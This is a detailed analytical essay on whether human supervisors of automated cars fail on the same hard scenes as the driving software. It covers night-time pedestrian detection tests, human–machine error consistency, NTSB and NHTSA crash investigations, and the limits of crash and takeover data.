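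Other experiments that combine automation with different hazards or visibility do not fill the gap. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* reports two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants, that ranged from manual to highly automated driving. Participants responded quickly to stop signs, crossing pedestrians and braking cars, but often did nothing when a failure left their own car driving slowly. The obvious events were evidently easier to catch than the subtle malfunction. However, manual drivers cannot experience that malfunction, so it has no manual baseline. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* varied visibility, but in Level 3 driving, which does not require constant supervision.

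### Short sessions and expected failures

Most of these participants had reason to expect trouble. Lee and colleagues' drivers faced an event about once a minute, and participants in the unreliable-automation experiments faced one about every three minutes. Drivers in the motorcycle study faced a failure on every run, and each run lasted less than two minutes. A car owner might go weeks without a failure. If Fu and colleagues' result is a guide, supervisors on real roads will do considerably worse than those who have just seen the automation fail.

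Victor and colleagues came closer to real use by staging a surprise after 30 uneventful minutes. But their test was unrealistic in ways that might have increased the crash rate. Two researchers rode in the car, one as a safety driver, and the balloon car did not look like a real one. Some drivers said hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene. People might try harder to avoid a pedestrian on a public road.

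Longer sessions would be more realistic, but participants would also become less vigilant. Lee and colleagues cite a 40-minute experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which people's ability to detect hazards declined more under partial automation than in manual driving. To separate this decline from the effect of scene difficulty, researchers would need to present easy and hard hazards after equally long drives.

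Simulators are also least realistic for the darkest scenes. A projector cannot reproduce the range of brightness on an unlit road, from a black coat to oncoming headlights, so a simulated pedestrian may be easier or harder to see than a real one. Testing on a closed road at night would solve this problem, and researchers already test manual drivers this way.

The most informative experiment would give drivers a long, uneventful trip, either manual or automated, followed by one easy or hard hazard. Each driver can be fully surprised only once, so each of the four combinations would need its own group. If crash rates averaged about 28%, as in Victor and colleagues' study, each group would need roughly 160 drivers for an 80% chance of detecting that the hard hazard raised supervisors' crash rate by 20 percentage points more than it raised manual drivers'. The total would be more than 600 drivers,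 about eight times as many as faced the silent failure on the Swedish track.

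## Whether machine perception fails on the same scenes as human vision

Staged failures show how supervisors respond, but not which scenes cause the software to fail. Tests of the software can identify those scenes, and some also test people on the same images.

Dark roads are hard for people and cameras, but much less so for lidar. Reflective strips make pedestrians far easier for people to recognise, yet some cars do not brake for a pedestrian wearing them. When a person and a neural network label the same images, they get the same ones wrong more often than by chance, though usually less often than two people do. The best recent models make more humanlike errors than older ones did.

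### Emergency braking at night

In a car with automatic emergency braking, the human drives and the software steps in if the human fails, which is the reverse of a supervised automated car. The crashes it prevents are mostly ones the driver was about to have, so crash records give some idea of how software copes with hazards that drivers fail to handle. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) cites a 2022 analysis which found that systems with pedestrian detection cut pedestrian crashes by 27%, but found no such benefit on unlit roads at night.

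This is some of the best evidence that people and software both fail in the dark. But some of those drivers were probably tired, drunk or looking away, so it doesn't show that poor visibility explains the human failures.

Pedestrian detection systems have improved. AAA, a US motoring organisation, warned in its *Pedestrian Detection Research Fact Sheet* (2019) that they performed worst at night. In AAA's tests, the rate at which cars avoided the pedestrian at night rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

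Kidd and Spivey drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h in the dark towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published their tests. The table shows the percentage of its speed that each car lost before reaching the mannequin, so 100% means it stopped in time.

| Mannequin's clothing (no road lighting) | Headlights | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
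|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black | High beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black with a reflective jacket | Low beams | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | Low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda had trouble with black clothing on an unlit road, as people do, and high beams helped. On low beams, the Honda hit the mannequin at full speed. The average driver in Black and colleagues' experiment would have stopped in time from the same speed, but those drivers knew to look for pedestrians.

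The reflective strips had opposite effects on people and cars. In Black and colleagues' study, drivers recognised pedestrians wearing such strips from much farther away than those in plain black. The Mazda slowed somewhat for a mannequin in plain black but not at all for one with strips, even under bright road lighting. With road lighting, the Honda slowed for a mannequin in black or white clothing but not for one with the strips or the jacket. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected the strips as separate pieces rather than as one human form.

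AAA found something similar with the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. AASHTO Journal reports that the effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. A supervisor is a good backup in these scenes because the person the car fails to detect is unusually easy for a human to see.

Machines also differ greatly from one another. The Subaru hit the mannequin in 1 of 53 trials, while the Honda hit it in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that did not respond to the strips had radar. The study was small, with at most three trials per condition, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

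### What each sensor can see

A camera, like an eye, needs light from the scene. *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions* puts the effective range of headlights at about 50 metres on low beam and 150 metres on high beam. Beyond that range, an unlit pedestrian reflects little light to either the driver or the camera. Lidar and radar measure reflections of their own signals, so headlight range does not limit them.

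| Condition | Eye and camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | See little beyond the headlights | Works about as well as by day | No effect |
| Glare | Bright lights can hide a dark object nearby | Little effect from headlights, some from direct sun | No effect |
| Rain and fog | Lose contrast and detail | Drops scatter the laser light and shorten the range | Little effect |
| Distance | The image shrinks | Fewer laser points land on the object | Harder to tell neighbouring objects apart |

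Radar passes through fog because its waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet. But it produces a coarse picture. A radar that can separate directions one degree apart cannot distinguish objects less than about 0.9 metres apart at 50 metres, so it cannot make out a pedestrian's arms and legs.

Lidar shows shape much better, but only at moderate distances. If its beams are 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees apart vertically, about 55 points will land on an adult 50 metres away, 14 at 100 metres and 3 or 4 at 200 metres. With so few points, the software might detect something without being able to identify it.

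Glare can hide a pedestrian from a human driver. *Area-wide real-world test scenarios of poor visibility* reconstructs a fatal crash in the German state of Saxony, in which a driver could see the pedestrian inside the headlight beam but not when the pedestrian was outside it, beyond the lights of an oncoming car. Cameras have the same problem, although some handle high contrast better than others.

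Lidar can detect people in the dark when cameras cannot. *Evaluation of Roadside LiDAR-Based and Vision-Based Multi-Model All-Traffic Trajectory Data* compared the two at an intersection in December 2020. Both detected every pedestrian during four daytime hours, but between midnight and 4 a.m. the lidar detected all four people who crossed and the camera detected none. These were fixed roadside sensors, with no headlights to help the camera. But Uber's lidar also worked in the dark from a moving car, detecting Herzberg from much farther away than most drivers would recognise someone in black on an unlit road.

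A car that detects pedestrians in the dark by lidar leaves fewer of them for the supervisor to catch, which lowers the covariance between machine and human failures. The remaining failures are more likely to involve identifying an object the lidar has detected or predicting its path, as happened in Tempe. An attentive person may be good at both tasks. The benefit disappears if the software does not respond to an object until the camera has identified it.

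People also have an advantage at night because they can infer what they can't yet see. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes how drivers anticipate an oncoming car from the glow of its headlights, while ordinary detectors detect the car only once its outline is visible. Researchers have since trained software to use that glow too, so this advantage may not last.

### Hidden and unusual road users

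Camera-based detection used to be much worse than human vision even in ordinary scenes. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) compared the best software of the time with people who looked for pedestrians in single frames of driving video. The people did far better, even though the frames appeared in random order so that they could not use motion as a cue.

Current software detects most nearby, unobstructed pedestrians. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested a standard detector on images edited to place pedestrians and cars in the paths of vehicles travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. The detector found between 97.5% and 99.9% of the added objects, depending on the object and the image set. Detection was slightly worse farther away, even at these short distances: in the harder image set, the detector missed 1.5% of crossing pedestrians half a second's travel away and 4.2% of those two seconds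 away.

Night scenes remain harder for cameras. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) shows a detector missing two people in the middle of a lit street at night and two more on the sidewalk. The detector was set to report only objects it identified with at least 80% confidence. A lower threshold would catch more people but also produce more false alarms, the problem that led Uber to delay its car's braking.

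*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors struggled most with partly hidden pedestrians when the lower body was covered, as when a person stands behind a parked car. They also missed more pedestrians seen from the side than from the front or back, which is worrying because a person crossing the road is side-on to an approaching driver. A head and shoulders above a car bonnet are probably obvious to most people, so human and machine failures should overlap less in this case than when the car hides the person completely.

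Children are harder than adults for both machines and human drivers to detect. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four image collections and found a 20.14% higher miss rate for children than for adults. The difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. The paper notes that children take up less of the image. A smaller figure is also harder for a driver to recognise at a distance.

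Other unusual road users may be hard for software mainly because its training data contained few of them. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) attributes detectors' bias against vulnerable pedestrians more to the data than to network design.

*BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tested whether newer, more general models cope better. It used three small vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can answer questions about a picture. The models had to name the main type of hazard in 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, and they were right 38%, 35% and 28% of the time. The most accurate one put 85% of the scenes in the category for rickshaws and similar vehicles. That category was correct for only 41% of the 500 scenes, but choosing it every time would still have been more accurate than any of the three models.

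In these errors, the models picked out a conspicuous vehicle and missed less obvious dangers, such as pedestrians' behaviour or a large vehicle blocking the view. A local driver used to rickshaws would be less likely to make this mistake, though a visitor might. The researchers did not test people separately from the annotators who supplied the correct answers. None of the three models was built to drive a car.

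### Error consistency

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) showed the same images to people and to neural networks and counted an agreement whenever both were right or both were wrong. This measure can show whether people and machines fail on the same images within a category, which comparing miss rates across categories cannot.

Raw agreement is misleading because accurate observers agree on most images anyway. As *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out, two observers who are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never make the same mistake. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), corrects for this:

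κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent observers with those accuracies would agree. A κ of 1 means the observers being compared are always right and wrong on the same images, 0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

Suppose a person and a machine each get 80 of 100 images right. If their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images, and both should be wrong on 4. If both are instead wrong on 10, they are both right on 70, so they agree on 80%, and κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38. The person's error rate is then 20% on all images but 50% on those the machine gets wrong.

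*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) shows that the numerator of this fraction is twice the covariance between human and machine difficulty. In a supervised car, the same covariance raises the rate at which the automation and its human supervisor both fail.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give a more intuitive reading. If two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the same overlap. If each has an overall miss rate of e, the conditional miss rate is therefore:

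P(person misses, given that the machine misses) = e + κ(1 − e)

In the example, this gives 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 50%. When misses are rare, even a small κ makes a large difference. With an overall miss rate of 1%, a κ of 0.07 would raise the conditional miss rate to about 8%, and a κ of 0.3 to about 31%.

### How similar the errors are

The first measurements suggested that people and networks made very different mistakes. In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331, but ResNet-50, a standard network, had a κ of 0.068 with people. Its κ with another network, designed to resemble the brain, was 0.711. On line drawings, one pair of differently built networks reached 0.793.

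By this measure, a person was a much better backup for a network than a second network. But all the networks were trained on the same set of images, which may partly explain why they made similar errors.

Newer models make mistakes more like the ones people make. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 on a newer set of image distortions. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) compared models on 17 sets of altered images. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 object silhouettes.

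| Study | Images | Two people | Person and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | One object's shape with another's texture | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Wolff and colleagues | 17 sets of altered images | 0.43 | 0.26 to 0.31 |
| Wolff and colleagues, filtering the machine's input | The same | 0.43 | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| Athreya and Malladi, four best models | Silhouettes | 0.49 | 0.54 to 0.59 |

The rows use different images, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. In 2020, models' errors were already more human-like on silhouettes than on the other altered images. Still, four of the newest commercial models now agree with a group of people about which silhouettes are hard at least as closely as two people typically agree with each other. If driving systems use similar models, the supervisor's errors may overlap with the software's more than older results suggest.

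More accurate models do not necessarily make errors on the same images as people. Of the 34 models that recognised silhouettes more accurately than people, 30 had a lower κ with people than two people had with each other. Wolff and colleagues argue that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people do not, so its errors should be less like theirs. A machine that is nearly always right also makes few errors, so it can have few in common with people.

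Blurring the images given to a model made its errors more like people's, even though the people had seen sharp images. The researchers think this is because the eye and early visual system also lose fine detail, especially when an image appears for only a fifth of a second, as it did in these tests. Cameras also lose detail when the lens is dirty or an object is far away, so their errors might be more like people's in those conditions. This is a guess, because the study did not use road scenes and supervisors usually have longer to look.

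Klein and colleagues found that many of these measurements are imprecise. With 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for κ can span about 0.2, and they recommend using at least 1,000. Their reanalysis of an earlier comparison of people with 52 networks confirmed that people agreed more with each other than with machines. However, most differences between networks were too uncertain to rank them. Silhouette results based on only 80 images therefore need to be repeated.

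### Which kinds of degradation people and machines share

Darkness and bad weather change an image in several ways at once. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared these effects separately in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*. They placed the distortions on a common scale of difficulty, based on how much each one lowered human accuracy.

Low contrast produced some of the most consistent errors. Even when it made images very hard, people strongly agreed about which ones they could still recognise. Convolutional networks, an older but still common design, agreed with people about as well as other networks did. When noise or blur made images equally hard, the convolutional networks' agreement with people fell almost to zero, though vision-language models still agreed well with people on blurred images.

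Darkness may affect human and machine vision in both shared and separate ways. A dark coat against a dark road has low contrast for both the supervisor and the camera, but grain in the camera's night image affects only the software. How much human and machine failures overlap at night may therefore depend on how much of the difficulty comes from the scene and how much from the camera.

These κ values probably understate the overlap across ordinary driving. Researchers usually calculate κ separately at each level of distortion and then average the results. The average measures whether people and machines make errors on the same images at a given contrast, but doesn't capture that both make more errors as contrast falls.

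A low κ also does not make an impossibly hard scene safe. In 11 of the 65 distortion conditions that Xu and colleagues examined, people did no better than guessing. If a machine also fails on nearly all of those images, κ is not very informative, but almost every machine failure would also be a human one.

### Comparisons on driving scenes

Measurements on actual road scenes are scarcer. *CoSafe* compared a detector with a human annotator on 60 dashcam frames involving a pedestrian. The annotator judged the pedestrian clearly visible in 28 frames. The detector found the pedestrian in three of those 28 and in none of the other 32.

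If "not clearly visible" counts as a human miss, the published figures imply the following:

| | Detector found the pedestrian | Detector missed the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Clear to the annotator | 3 | 25 |
| Not clear to the annotator | 0 | 32 |

The annotator missed 53% of all the pedestrians and 56% of those that the detector missed, and κ is about 0.11. The detector missed so many pedestrians that κ could not have been higher, since all three that it detected were in clear frames. The low κ is therefore not evidence that the two found different scenes hard. Klein and colleagues warn about this effect of unequal accuracy. The comparison shows that a person can see many pedestrians that a poor detector misses, but not how a better detector's errors would overlap with a person's.

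*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) compares people and models on the same questions about driving scenes. Both scored below 70% in most categories on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, and both did better at judging whether vehicles were moving and at detecting traffic lights. Some kinds of question seem hard for both, but the scores are reported by category, so people and models may have made errors on different scenes.

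Even a strong link between human and machine difficulty may not show how well supervisors will handle the scenes on which machines fail. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that machines did worse on images that took people longer to label or about which people disagreed. Sorting the same kind of data by how hard the images were for machines gave a contrasting result. Machines may fail on most images that are hard for people and also on many that are easy. Because supervisors have to deal with the machine's failures, tests of people should use the images on which machines fail.

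### Where the overlap is strongest

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence and on how the sensors work. Tests of both people and cars support the camera ratings in the first two rows, but the other ratings rest more on inference. "Reversed" means a scene is easier than usual for people but harder for the machine.

| Scene | Overlap with cameras alone | Overlap with lidar as well |
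|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing on an unlit road | Strong | Weak, unless the camera must confirm the object |
| Reflective strips at night | Reversed for some cars | Unknown |
| Glare from oncoming headlights | Probably strong | Probably weak |
| Dense fog | Probably strong | Probably strong, but weaker with radar |
| Pedestrian completely hidden by a vehicle | Strong | Strong |
| Pedestrian with only the legs hidden | Probably weak | Probably weak |
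| Unfamiliar vehicles and riders | Probably weak | Probably weak |

Ambiguous debris, such as a bag that might be a rock, is missing from the table because none of these tests covers it.

Developers could deliberately change this pattern. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes that software should keep working under any image change that people can tolerate. The study tested 2,000 people on pictures of cars degraded by frost, blur, noise and other effects, then turned the results into requirements that a computer can check. Software that met such requirements perfectly would fail only where people also tend to fail. It would fail less often, but the supervisor would catch a smaller share of its failures.

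## Crashes and takeovers recorded on public roads

Investigators have described several fatal crashes besides Tempe in enough detail to ask whether the scene was hard for the software, for an attentive person or for both. The scene was most clearly hard for both in a 2023 Arizona crash in low sun. In three other fatal crashes the supervisor was not paying attention, and an attentive person would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A non-fatal crash involved a child who was hidden from view and a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

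| Crash | Hard for the software? | Hard for an attentive person? | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016: truck crossing the highway by day | Yes | Probably not | Inattentive |
| San Antonio, 2024: stopped car on a lit highway at night | Yes | Somewhat | Looking at a screen |
| Philadelphia, 2024: stopped cars on a curve at night | Yes | Yes at 72 mph, less so at the 45 mph limit | Impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone |
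| Rimrock, 2023: people and cars stopped in sun glare | Yes | Yes | Attention unknown |
| Santa Monica, 2026: child running from behind a parked car | Yes | Yes | None in the car |

Crash records can't show how common each kind is, because they leave out the failures that supervisors caught.

### A truck across the highway

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a partial automation system, drove into the side of a semitrailer as the truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The crash killed the Tesla's driver. Tesla wrote soon afterwards that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. If so, the same conditions made the trailer hard to detect for both the system and the human supervising it.

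The official investigations point to inattention instead. NHTSA calculated that the driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, the car would travel about 760 feet in that time, roughly three times the distance it needed to brake to a stop. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to detect traffic crossing the car's path, so it might have missed the truck against any background. It also found that the driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and that the car detected hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

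The car had no camera on the driver, so the NTSB inferred inattention from the lack of any braking or steering and from how the driver had used the system. A pale trailer against a bright sky may have been a little harder to notice than a dark one, but that probably doesn't explain why the driver missed it for seven seconds.

### Stopped cars at night

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, hit stationary cars on highways at night, killing three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered before impact. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

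The software failed partly because Ford designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore, above 65 mph, vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. The sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and Ford worried about sudden, unnecessary braking. Automatic emergency braking could still have activated, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems based on radar and cameras to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at night and at highway speed. In the second crash, the software first registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact.

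In the first crash, in San Antonio, Texas, a Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a straight, lit highway. Some of its rear lights were probably on. The Ford's driver had a clear view of it for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at 75 mph, but spent nearly all of the last 5 seconds before the crash looking at the screen that showed directions. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The car had warned the driver twice in the 30 seconds before the crash to look at the road.

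The NTSB concluded that the driver had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and start to avoid it. That is probably right, but 12 seconds overstates the opportunity. A driver who sees a car far ahead at night still has to work out that it is not moving, and the NTSB thought that the main cue would have been the growth of its image. For a car of width W at distance D, approached at speed v, the image grows at a rate of roughly:

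Wv / D²

Drivers are commonly assumed to notice this growth once it reaches 0.003 radians per second. For a car 1.75 metres wide, approached at 33.4 metres per second (75 mph), that happens about 140 metres away, 4 seconds before impact. Braking at 0.8 g takes 71 metres, so the driver has about 2 seconds to start braking. An alert person driving manually would probably have stopped. A supervisor who took 2.4 seconds, the average in Merat and Jamson's experiment, would have hit the Honda at about 30 mph. Flashing hazard lights might have given either of them more time, and changing lanes takes less room than stopping.

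The second crash, in Philadelphia, gave drivers less time. Two cars had stopped on a curve where the line of sight was at least 524 feet. The Ford, traveling at 71 to 72 mph, would cover that distance in about 5 seconds, compared with nearly 8 seconds at the 45 mph limit. A Hyundai ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars and may have hidden them from the Ford for part of its approach. The Hyundai's driver then lost control and hit the barriers.

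But the Ford's driver was in no state to use even that. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She was also probably using a phone held in front of her. The car's monitoring system recorded her as looking at the road throughout the last 5 seconds, because it could not distinguish a phone in her line of sight from the road behind it.

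At both sites, a driver ahead of the Ford had to change lanes suddenly to avoid the stopped cars, so the hazards were probably harder than average for people as well as for the software. That fits a positive covariance, but as in Tempe, the supervisors' inattention is enough to explain why they did nothing.

### Low sun in Arizona

In late November 2023, a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit and killed 71-year-old Johna Story on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Story had got out of a vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in the glare. According to police, as reported by KQED, the Tesla hit both Story and a Toyota 4Runner that had stopped to help.

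The police did not charge the Tesla's driver, because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona* reports that police said glare had also contributed to the first collision. If the people in that collision were driving manually, the same glare contributed to a crash that did not involve automation.

A person watching the road still had some reason to slow down. In the Tesla's video, as Carscoops describes it, the road ahead is impossible to see, but a car in the right lane is slowing, other vehicles are parked on the shoulder and someone is waving at traffic. The 4Runner's driver had managed to stop, but the Tesla's driver wrote to police that "by the time I saw them, I had no place to go".

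Of the fatal crashes, this one best supports the objection. Glare seems to have hidden the same people and cars from both the driver and the cameras. The case is still ambiguous, because investigators have published no record of where the driver was looking, and a supervisor may be less likely than a manual driver to slow down before glare blocks the view.

### NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

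NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, including the one that killed Story. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

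NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's software detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras, and whether it then warns the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect the conditions, or did not alert the driver to them, "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions in which the software either did not detect the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of those crashes, the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

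Tesla relies on cameras alone. It began to drop radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. It began work on an update to that software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona death to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the problem with glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had received it. According to Transport Topics, Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the problem.

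In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA told Tesla that drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired the software or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency asked how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility and then to warn the driver. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla had until 12 August to answer. The investigation remained open in July, with no recall announced.

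The nine crashes probably involve misplaced trust as well as shared difficulty. The letter lists public statements that might encourage drivers to trust the car too much, including Elon Musk's claim that the system "can operate in all conditions". An earlier warning could help with both problems, though it can't make a hidden car visible. It can alert a driver squinting into the sun that the software is also having trouble and the car needs to slow down.

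The investigation largely excludes dark, unlit roads. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear ordinary darkness. A pedestrian dressed in black beyond the headlights' reach might therefore fall outside the investigation's scope, although the evidence that both people and cameras fail is strongest for such cases.

### A child behind a parked car

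On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child, who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

Waymo built the model behind the second figure, and a small change in the model's assumed response time would change the result a lot. In a rough calculation where both the car and the modelled person brake at 0.8 g, the car takes about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the person takes about 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The person therefore starts to brake about 2 metres later, or about a quarter of a second at 17 mph, which is a believable difference between a computer and an attentive driver.

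The comparison also assumes that the person starts at the same speed as the car. With its other assumptions unchanged, a person who approached at 12 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. Many drivers, though not all, might slow down that much beside a double-parked car at school drop-off time. NHTSA opened an investigation into, among other things, whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school.

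A supervisor would probably not have helped in the final second. If Waymo's figures are right, the software started braking before an attentive person could have. To prevent the collision, a supervisor would have had to decide earlier, while the child was still hidden, that 17 mph was too fast for that street.

### What fleet statistics add

*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with partial or fuller automation with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most similar circumstances, but they were 5.25 times as likely as human-driven vehicles to crash at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as likely to crash when turning.

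Most of these automated vehicles had a person in the driver's seat, so in some of the crashes both the software and its supervisor failed. The dawn and dusk result could mean that the software performs worse in changing light and that supervisors don't make up for it, which would be some evidence for the objection.

Other explanations are just as plausible. The data came from crash reports, which do not show how many miles each group drove in each kind of light. Suppose automated vehicles did 10% of their driving at dawn and dusk and people did 2%. Even with identical risks per mile, the odds that a crash happened at those times would be more than five times as high for automated vehicles as for human drivers. Also, in many crashes of automated vehicles, somebody else runs into them, and the software and its supervisor may both be unable to prevent those.

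The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety later compared crash rates instead, controlling for headlight quality and visibility. The NTSB reports that the institute found Nissan and BMW models with partial automation did not crash less often than the same or similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The result suggests that partial automation brought no large safety benefit overall, but an overall rate can't show whether supervisors did worse in hard driving scenarios.

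The main US collection of partial automation crashes is a poor basis for such comparisons. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash was serious enough, such as one where an airbag deployed or someone went to hospital. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and no other carmaker had reported more than 99.

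Tesla may have more crashes because its owners use the system more, but its cars also transmit crash data to the company automatically. Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an owner's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes in poor visibility.

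Crash reports may be wrong about whether the software was driving. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he or she had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). A researcher who relied on the driver's first account would have wrongly counted the crash as a failure of both the software and the driver supervising it.

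### Why crash files cannot give the conditional miss rate

Even a complete and accurate list of crashes would omit most cases in which the supervisor corrects a software failure. If the software misses a stopped car and the supervisor brakes in time, for example, there is usually no damage, police report or investigation. Investigators therefore almost always study cases in which both the software and the supervisor failed. Crash files alone cannot be used to calculate the conditional miss rate, which is the share of software failures that the supervisor also misses, because they do not contain the total number of software failures.

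Take ten crashes in which the software missed a hazard and the supervisor did not correct it in time. These invented figures show two histories that could lie behind them:

| | Supervisors catch 50% | Supervisors catch 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Software failures | 20 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the supervisor | 10 | 990 |
| Crashes | 10 | 10 |

The ten files would look the same whether supervision stops only half of the software's failures or works very well but the software fails 50 times as often.

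Sorting the crashes by scene does not solve the problem. Suppose that six of the ten happened in the dark and four in daylight:

| | Dark | Daylight |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 6 | 4 |
| Software failures, first history | 600 | 400 |
| Conditional miss rate | 1% | 1% |
| Software failures, second history | 12 | 400 |
| Conditional miss rate | 50% | 1% |

In the first history, darkness doesn't affect supervisors, and most of the crashes happen at night only because the software fails more often then. In the second, darkness severely impairs supervisors. Only the second history supports the objection, and it's impossible to tell from the crashes alone which one is true.

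NHTSA's nine crashes likewise do not show that supervisors do worse in glare than elsewhere, because the agency looked specifically for crashes in poor visibility. Owners may have taken over successfully thousands of times when the sun blinded the cameras, or hardly ever. In its July letter, the agency asked Tesla for monthly mileage and detailed data on each crash, but did not directly ask how often drivers took over in glare or fog and avoided a crash.

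### What takeover reports record and omit

Takeover reports are the obvious place to look for failures that human supervisors caught in time to prevent a crash, which crash records omit. For years California required companies testing automated driving systems on its roads to list every "disengagement" in which the software failed or the test driver had to take control for safety. Each entry gave the date, the road type, who or what ended automated driving, and a short description of the cause. The companies also reported their test mileage.

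Not every takeover catches a software error, though. A cautious test driver may brake for a pedestrian whom the software was about to avoid anyway. Counting that as a caught error makes supervisors look better than they are, particularly in scenes that make them nervous. If test drivers take over early whenever the road is dark, the reports will contain many night-time takeovers but little evidence of how people cope when the software misses someone. Other disengagements begin with a warning from the software, so they don't show how people handle failures that come without one.

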